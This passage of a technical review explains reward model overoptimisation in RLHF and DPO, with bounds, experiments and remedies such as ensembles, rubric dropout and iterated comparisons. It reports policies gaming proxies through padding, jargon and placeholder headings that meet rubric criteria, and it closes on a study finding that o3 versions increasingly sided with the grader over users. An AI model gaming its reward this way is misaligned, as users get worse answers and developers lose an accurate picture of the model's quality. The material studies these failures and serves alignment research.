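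Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With weak KL penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models usually did best after a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest models started to decline almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO declined little or not at all. A developer who trains for one full pass by default may therefore stop well after the win rate has peaked.

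Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so these results don't settle which of the two formulas describes DPO.

The implicit reward poorly predicted the decline. Among models of the same size, its accuracy at ranking preference pairs had no clear relationship with the win rate. One reason is that DPO's loss depends only on the answers in the pairs. In an example from Rafailov and colleagues, a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the reverse. A policy that splits its probability equally between those two minimises the loss, but so does one that almost always gives the third answer, which nobody has judged.

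Later work has found similar declines in other settings. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between the 15th and 45th of 476 training steps. Over the same period, its accuracy on 84 new questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set had dropped by 43 percentage points, and the answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

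The KL divergence logged at step 45 was only 0.007 nats, which would be remarkably early for a decline. But if that figure covered whole answers, accuracy could have changed by at most about 8 points between the two checkpoints. The figure may instead be an average per token, which would add up to about 2 nats over a 300-token answer. Chance may also account for part of the fall. KL thresholds from different papers are comparable only if they use the same units.

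The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the eventual decline as "a structural guarantee". That goes further than the evidence, given the results for the largest IPO model and the cases in which best-of-n keeps improving. The survey also covers reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. In validation tests, these models judged answers better than reward models without written reasoning, but the advantage shrank and often reversed when researchers trained policies against them. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to how much optimisation a reward model can withstand.

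### How much optimisation can the comparisons support?

Gao and colleagues left open how the right amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit in their setting without shared features, a large pool of possible responses whose qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool relevant. The reward model learns from M comparisons between pairs chosen without any knowledge of their quality, and the policy can move at most K nats from the starting model. Its average gain in true reward is then at most

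σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof limits the gain in two ways and takes the smaller limit. The limit from the KL budget uses a general inequality. If a policy moves K nats, the new average of any quantity f is at most K plus the logarithm of the old average of exp(f). Let f be t times an answer's quality above average, where t is any positive number. For a normal distribution, the logarithm of the old average of exp(f) is t²σ²/2, so

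gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This is true for every t. The right-hand side is smallest when t is √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The data limit how much the policy can improve, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. Any other response has average expected quality, so choosing it brings no expected gain. The policy can therefore do no better than always choosing the best relevant response that someone has compared. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are relevant.

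Let Z be the best one's quality above average, or zero if none is better than average. Then exp(tZ) can't exceed 1 plus the sum of exp(t × quality above average) over all the relevant compared responses. The average of that total is at most (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms gives

average Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This is the same expression as before with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same choice of t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

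Suppose 1% of the pool is relevant to each prompt. With 600 comparisons, the gain can't exceed 2.3 standard deviations, and a KL budget of 2.6 nats is enough to allow that gain. With 300,000 comparisons, the maximum gain is 4.2 standard deviations and the corresponding KL budget is 8.7 nats, equivalent to picking the best of about 16,000 samples. Multiplying the number of comparisons by 500 less than doubles the possible gain.

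A well-designed set of comparisons can get fairly close to this limit. With M comparisons, Aouad and colleagues choose about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which gives a full ranking of those responses. When M and the KL budget are both large, the gain is at least 1/√2 of the limit, or about 71%. The same holds when the labels are noisy as in the Bradley-Terry model, although it may take more comparisons.

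These results suggest increasing the KL budget in line with log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one brings no further gain. This is hard to apply because a real developer has no obvious way to measure the fraction p. The limit also implies that the gain levels off rather than peaking and then falling. In this setting, an ideal reward model gives every uncompared response an average score, so optimising against it never lowers the expected true reward.

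### Testing the law on real reward models

Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them into 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained reward models on datasets ranging from 600 comparisons, drawn from two prompts, to all 300,000. For each reward model, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 samples and recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

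Curves of the form A + B·f(M) were fitted to the results of ten reward models at a time, with four choices of f. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each curve explains, for three sets of best-of-n results.

| Reward model and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
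| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The results clearly rule out a gain that grows in proportion to M or √M over this range, but they barely distinguish √log M from log M. Log M fitted slightly better for the smallest model with noisy labels, while statistical tests favoured √log M for the two larger models with exact labels. The abstract's figure of 97% to 99% applies only to exact labels. With noisy labels, which reversed about a third of the preferences, the fits ranged from about 95% to 96%.

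The two curves are hard to tell apart because they have almost the same shape over this range. As M goes from 600 to 300,000, log M rises from 6.4 to 12.6 and √log M from 2.5 to 3.6. A graph of one against the other is nearly a straight line, and adjusting the constants A and B removes most of the remaining difference. If the two curves agree at both ends of the tested range, the gains they predict from 600 to 300 million comparisons differ by only about 14%.

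The experiment measured the best gain for each M but did not test the law's prediction that the useful KL budget grows with log M. The theory also assumes that quality is normally distributed, which was only roughly true, since the gold scores for all four prompts the researchers examined were skewed towards low values.

A more basic difference is that none of the test prompts or answers appeared in the training comparisons. A reward model that could learn only about the answers people had compared would have gained nothing on this test. The real reward models did gain, so they must have learned patterns that carry over to new answers. The fraction p stands in for this generalisation by letting different prompts share responses, but the theory has no way to judge a response from its features.

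Shared features can raise the limit. Suppose quality is a weighted sum of features, as in the example of correct, complete and clear answers. Suppose also that quality and the reward model's scores are both normally distributed across the starting model's answers, with a correlation of 0.9. Optimising with a KL budget of K nats then gains 0.9 · σ√(2K), for any K. With 18 nats, the gain is 5.4 standard deviations. Without shared features, 10,000 comparisons can't support a gain of more than 3.3 standard deviations if p is 1%, whatever the KL budget. The number of comparisons needed to reach a correlation of 0.9 depends mainly on the number of features, not on the number of possible answers.

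That formula never reaches a peak because it assumes that each feature stays equally valuable however far the policy moves. The straight line in the opening example makes the same assumption about supporting details. This assumption lets the policy improve from 4 details to 10 without any example of an answer with more than 4, but it also makes the policy keep going past 16.

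## Why do reward models fail on unfamiliar answers, and what delays it?

A reward model often fails on unfamiliar answers because it has learned to reward features that correlated with quality in its training data but don't cause it. Optimisation then favours answers that have those features without the quality. Several remedies delay this failure, but each has drawbacks.

If the better answer is also the longer one in 90% of pairs, a reward model that only counts words would pick the better answer about 90% of the time. It would do no better than chance once the policy has learned to pad its answers.

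Length is one of several such features. Wang and colleagues add formatting and an authoritative tone, and argue that policies pick up these features because they are easier to produce than better reasoning. A confident tone can also mislead the people who supply the labels. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which training on human feedback made a model more persuasive, so people accepted its wrong answers more often. A reward model that fitted those people's judgements perfectly would accept the same wrong answers.

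Reward models can rely on shortcuts that work well for a long time. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) tested reward models under 69 changes between training and test data. They performed well under the most extreme changes, partly because they scored text higher when a language model assigns it high probability. But the same kind of reward model often failed when the test offered "$100" for answering incorrectly.

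### Accuracy on answers from elsewhere

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) found that a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.69% when they translated the answers into French, Spanish and German. They tested a single reward model on the summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. Liu and colleagues report the same figures but wrongly attribute the drop to replacing some of the words in the answers with random ones.

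| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translation had roughly the same effect as randomly changing 15% of the words, which was tested separately. Neither test used answers from another model, so the figures are weak evidence of what happens when a policy develops its own style.

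Lin and colleagues measured a gap of up to seven points between DPO's implicit reward and an explicit reward model across five settings. The survey also attributes this gap to answers coming from a different model, but only one of the settings changed the source of the answers and nothing else.

Lin and colleagues' results also show that an explicit reward model can lose accuracy on one unfamiliar dataset but not on another. They trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback and tested it on HH-RLHF, a set of human choices between chatbot answers. It scored 58.0%, while a model trained on HH-RLHF itself scored 70.4%. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, the UltraFeedback model scored 74.4%, slightly more than the 74.1% of a model trained on those conversations. The loss probably depends on whether the same features indicate quality in both datasets.

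The calibration error in the table is the average gap between a reward model's confidence in its choices and how often it is right. When LeVine and colleagues changed a few words in the answers, accuracy fell faster than confidence. When they changed most of the words, confidence fell too and the gap almost closed. The reward model was most overconfident about answers that were only slightly unfamiliar. A policy reaches these answers first as it moves away from the training data.

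LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar answers from the reward model's scores. Given one example with translated answers and one without, their check identified the translated one 73% of the time (guessing would get 50%). A threshold that classified 95% of one kind correctly misclassified 71% of the other, so the check was too weak to be used for deciding when to trust the reward model.

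### Why test accuracy gives little warning

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of answer pairs. Those answers come from earlier models, so the test can't include the answers the policy will later learn to write. Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, even though a policy can exploit mistakes that all favour the same feature, while scattered mistakes only slow improvement.

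Liu and colleagues collect evidence that accuracy is a poor guide even without further training. In one study they cite, the rank correlation of scores on RewardBench, a common test, with success at picking the best of n answers ranged from −0.4 to 0.4. They themselves compared six reward models that score reasoning steps, and one with a middling score on ProcessBench came first in four of six downstream tests.

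The ranking of reward models can also reverse on unfamiliar data. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models that output a number with language models that name the better answer. The models that output a number were more accurate on test data like the training data, but less accurate on data from another source.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, followed such a reversal through policy training. Their judges were language models that picked the better of two stories, some after writing out their reasoning and others by giving only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on the test set at every size, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each judge then labelled new stories for online DPO, and a larger gold evaluator rated the resulting policies.

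The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached the higher peak rating. Its lead averaged 126 points over all eight. Policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peaks, by an average of 130 points, compared with 60 for those trained with verdict-only judges.

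In one run, a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters trained a policy of the same size. The policy's gold Elo rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460, which means the final policy would lose to the peak version about 85% of the time. When the same model served as judge without any judge training, its policy was rated 542 at that step. The policy trained by the verdict-only judge peaked at 961.

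More judge training could also make a judge less useful. An earlier version of the reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. Raychev and colleagues suggest that judge training rewarded correct verdicts without checking the reasoning, which may have become unreliable on new kinds of story. They can't separate this explanation from the effect of the training method, because they trained the reasoning judges with reinforcement learning and the others with SFT.

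The gold evaluator is a 32-billion-parameter model trained on votes on Reddit stories, and it agrees with the votes on 79% of new pairs. It belongs to the same model family as the judges and gives verdicts without reasoning, so it may share the preferences of the verdict-only judges, which seemed to work best. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories from the policies at their peaks, it preferred the verdict-only judge's policy in 42, which is consistent with chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from that judge's policy began with the same line. The experiment is good evidence that the judge with higher test accuracy won't necessarily train the better policy, but weak evidence that reasoning harms a judge.

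### Changing the criteria during training

A written rubric can fail in the same way as a learned reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a cheap language model checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the policy's reward was the weighted share of criteria marked as met. Every 20 training steps, the researchers tested the policy on questions from a different source. The cheap judge and a stronger one from another developer both graded these answers, and the researchers used the stronger judge's score as a proxy for the true score.

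For an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on medical questions, the true score, given by the stronger judge, peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two judges widened from 29 to 44 points by the end. If the stronger judge were merely stricter by a fixed amount, its score would have kept rising too. On science questions, the true score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Late in training, the answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria such as "well-organized" with little content.

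The remedy is to leave out a random share of the criteria at each step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Suppose one answer leads by four points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being kept, both leads average two points, but the standard deviation is two points for the first answer and one for the second. Exploiting a single criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward. Yang and colleagues regard this as a motivating intuition, not an established explanation.

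The table gives the average true score over steps 400 to 600, in percent, by the share of criteria left out.

| Policy size | Medical, none | Medical, 30% | Medical, 50% | Science, none | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

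The method mostly slows the decline. Peak scores were nearly the same with and without it, and on the science task the 8-billion-parameter policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were left out. On the medical task, leaving out 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than leaving out none. Each condition was run only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

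Dropping criteria at random helps less when several of them express the same requirement. If three do, and each is dropped with a probability of 50%, the requirement is removed only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and kept or dropped each group as a whole, which improved the true score further at every policy size in both subjects.

### Larger reward models and ensembles

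Larger reward models delayed the decline in Gao and colleagues' tests. In the story-writing experiment, replacing a 4-billion-parameter verdict-only judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the peak gold rating from 1,488 to 1,719 for a 4-billion-parameter policy. But reasoning judges did best at 8 billion parameters, with a peak of 1,507 compared with 1,451 at 14 billion. Judging whole stories may need a larger reward model than judging short summaries, for which a small one was enough.

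*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found that larger reward models improved policies trained with PPO, but by much less than they improved best-of-n selection. With a reward model of fixed size, larger policies also gained less than smaller ones. A reward model of any size cannot learn which of two features matters if the two always occur together in its data.

An ensemble uses several reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. If their errors are independent, the average of five models has a typical error 55% smaller than a single model's. If half of the error variance is common to all five, the reduction is only 23%, and even an unlimited number of models can't reduce the error by more than 29%. Using the lowest score instead of the average is more cautious, because one low score is enough to hold an answer back. An answer that scores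 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1 has an average of 4.2 but a minimum of 1.

Coste and colleagues (2023) proposed combining ensembles with this kind of cautious optimisation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the improvements from plain averaging in that work as limited. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) concludes that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but don't eliminate it. Disagreement between models reveals only the errors they don't share. If every model has learned that longer answers are better, they will all score a padded answer too highly.

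Newer methods try to avoid running several models. Wolf and colleagues tested one that averages the models' parameters into a single model. Yang and colleagues see their random selection of criteria as an implicit ensemble that needs no extra judge.

### Being pessimistic about unfamiliar answers

A more direct approach lowers an answer's reward when the reward model has had little evidence about it. Suppose ε is the reward model's typical error on the reference policy's answers (the square root of its mean squared error). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its average error on a new policy's answers is at most

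ε · √(average of (π/π_ref)² over the reference policy's answers)

For best-of-n, the average under the square root is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. The possible error therefore grows roughly with √n, while the gain in proxy reward grows only with √(2 log n). Suppose proxy scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, their errors average zero on the reference policy's answers, and ε is 0.1.

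| Samples | Gain in proxy reward | Largest possible average error | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.29 | 1.48 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.57 | 1.77 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 1.13 | 1.70 |
| 18,500 | 4.00 | 9.62 | −5.62 |

These are worst cases, in which the errors occur in exactly the answers that selection favours. Random errors of the same size would do almost no harm.

Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n can get worse when n is too large and propose a pessimistic alternative that doesn't. It penalises the squared ratio in the bound instead of the KL divergence. The best policy under that penalty is

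π_ref(y | x) · max(0, (r(x, y) − λ)/β)

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. Under a KL penalty with β at 1, overestimating a rare answer by 10 points multiplies its probability by up to 22,000. Under the new penalty, it adds only 10 to the ratio between the answer's new and old probabilities.

This remedy treats rare bad answers and rare excellent ones alike, so protecting against the reward model's errors also removes some of the extrapolation that lets preference optimisation go further than copying.

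### Stopping early

A developer can also stop training before the true reward falls. In Yang and colleagues' medical test, the 8-billion-parameter policy trained on the full rubric peaked at 31.2%, above the 30.1% that the best version with missing criteria averaged later in training. Chance inflates the peak because it is the best of about 30 measurements, but stopping at the right time would have removed most of the need for another remedy.

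Finding that moment requires a better judge than the one used in training. The stronger judge in that study cost 20 times as much as the cheap one, so it graded only occasional tests. A stopping point from one run also doesn't carry over to another. When Raychev and colleagues trained policies of different sizes against the same reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320. The two smallest policies were still near their best when the runs ended at about step 460.

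A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model is a cruder way to limit optimisation, and it can stop a policy's improvement too soon. With a verdict-only judge, Raychev and colleagues measured a peak gold rating of 357 when the penalty strength β was 0.1 and 1,122 when it was 0.002. Those runs lasted only about 260 steps, so the weak penalty might have done worse later.

### Collecting new comparisons

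New comparisons on the policy's latest answers address the cause of the failure, because they train the reward model on the kind of answers the policy now writes. In the example of supporting details, once the policy wrote answers with 16 details, people would prefer an answer with 10 about 86% of the time. Those comparisons would reveal the mistake, which the original data did not.

Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of this process. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of the current policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. They then trained a new reward model and optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round, and gold scores rose. The gains became smaller after three rounds for most versions of the method, and a little overoptimisation remained in every version after four.

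The reward model did much better when it was trained on the comparisons from all rounds than when it was trained on only the latest round's comparisons or a sample of fixed size. A reward model trained only on recent answers probably stops penalising older mistakes, which the policy can then make again. However, training the reward model on all rounds takes more compute each time, and in practice people would have to supply the new labels.

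The choice of starting policy for each round involves another trade-off. Restarting from the original SFT model was reliable but limited how far the policy could be optimised. Continuing from an earlier round's policy saved work, but the policy often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, even with a corrected reward model.

### What comparisons leave out

Even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can lead to the wrong policy. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, give the example of a model that can't distinguish between three questions and so must use one strategy for all of them. The values below fit their example.

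| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.77 |

C has the best average but is never the best strategy for any question. Comparing every pair of strategies on every question gives A four wins, C three and B two. Standard RLHF picks the strategy with the most wins, which is A. Copying the best answer to each question does even worse, because the model would learn to use A two thirds of the time and B one third, for an average of 0.56.

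No other method can solve the problem from these comparisons, because they show which strategy is better on each question but not by how much. If C were worth only 0.1 on every question, every comparison would still have the same result, but A would be the right choice.

Zhao and colleagues prove that this can happen with any pretrained model and any training method, even with unlimited comparisons, fresh samples and no labelling errors. For some goals, the best policy the model could have learned is better than the one it did learn by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. The proof assumes that the model faces many more kinds of question than it can distinguish, because a model that recognised question 3 could switch to B.

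Noisy choices can help, because under the Bradley-Terry model they reveal the size of a difference in quality. But developers would have to know how noise relates to quality, and Zhao and colleagues show that the problem remains under another plausible rule for that relationship. A few direct scores are more dependable. The number of scores needed to keep the loss within a constant factor grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies.

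Strategy C resembles backtracking, in which a model stops to check and correct its own reasoning. Backtracking takes longer and is often unnecessary, but it corrects some answers that would otherwise be wrong. Zhao and colleagues gave a language model acting as the rater two correct answers to each of 50 reasoning questions, one with backtracking and one without. The rater preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. The test left out questions that can only be answered correctly with backtracking, so it shows that the rater tends to mark backtracking down when both answers are correct, but not how often the benefit of backtracking would outweigh this drawback.

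### Learning to please the grader

Training can also teach a policy to aim for the grader's approval instead of what the grader is supposed to measure. The two aims lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what people want. A more accurate reward model makes this true more often during training, so it can hide the difference between the aims without removing it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that separates the two aims. The researchers train a model on invented documents that change its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the example of two equivalent ways to write a loop in a program. If the documents state only that the grader prefers one way, a model might adopt it because it assumes that users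 prefer it too. The documents therefore also state that users or developers want the other way, and the researchers measure which preference the model follows.

They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its abilities, without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. The result covers one training run and depends on how well the invented documents changed the model's beliefs. It suggests that a policy can learn to seek its grader's approval as a goal in itself. If so, correcting the reward model's errors would change what the policy does to win approval, but the policy would still seek it.
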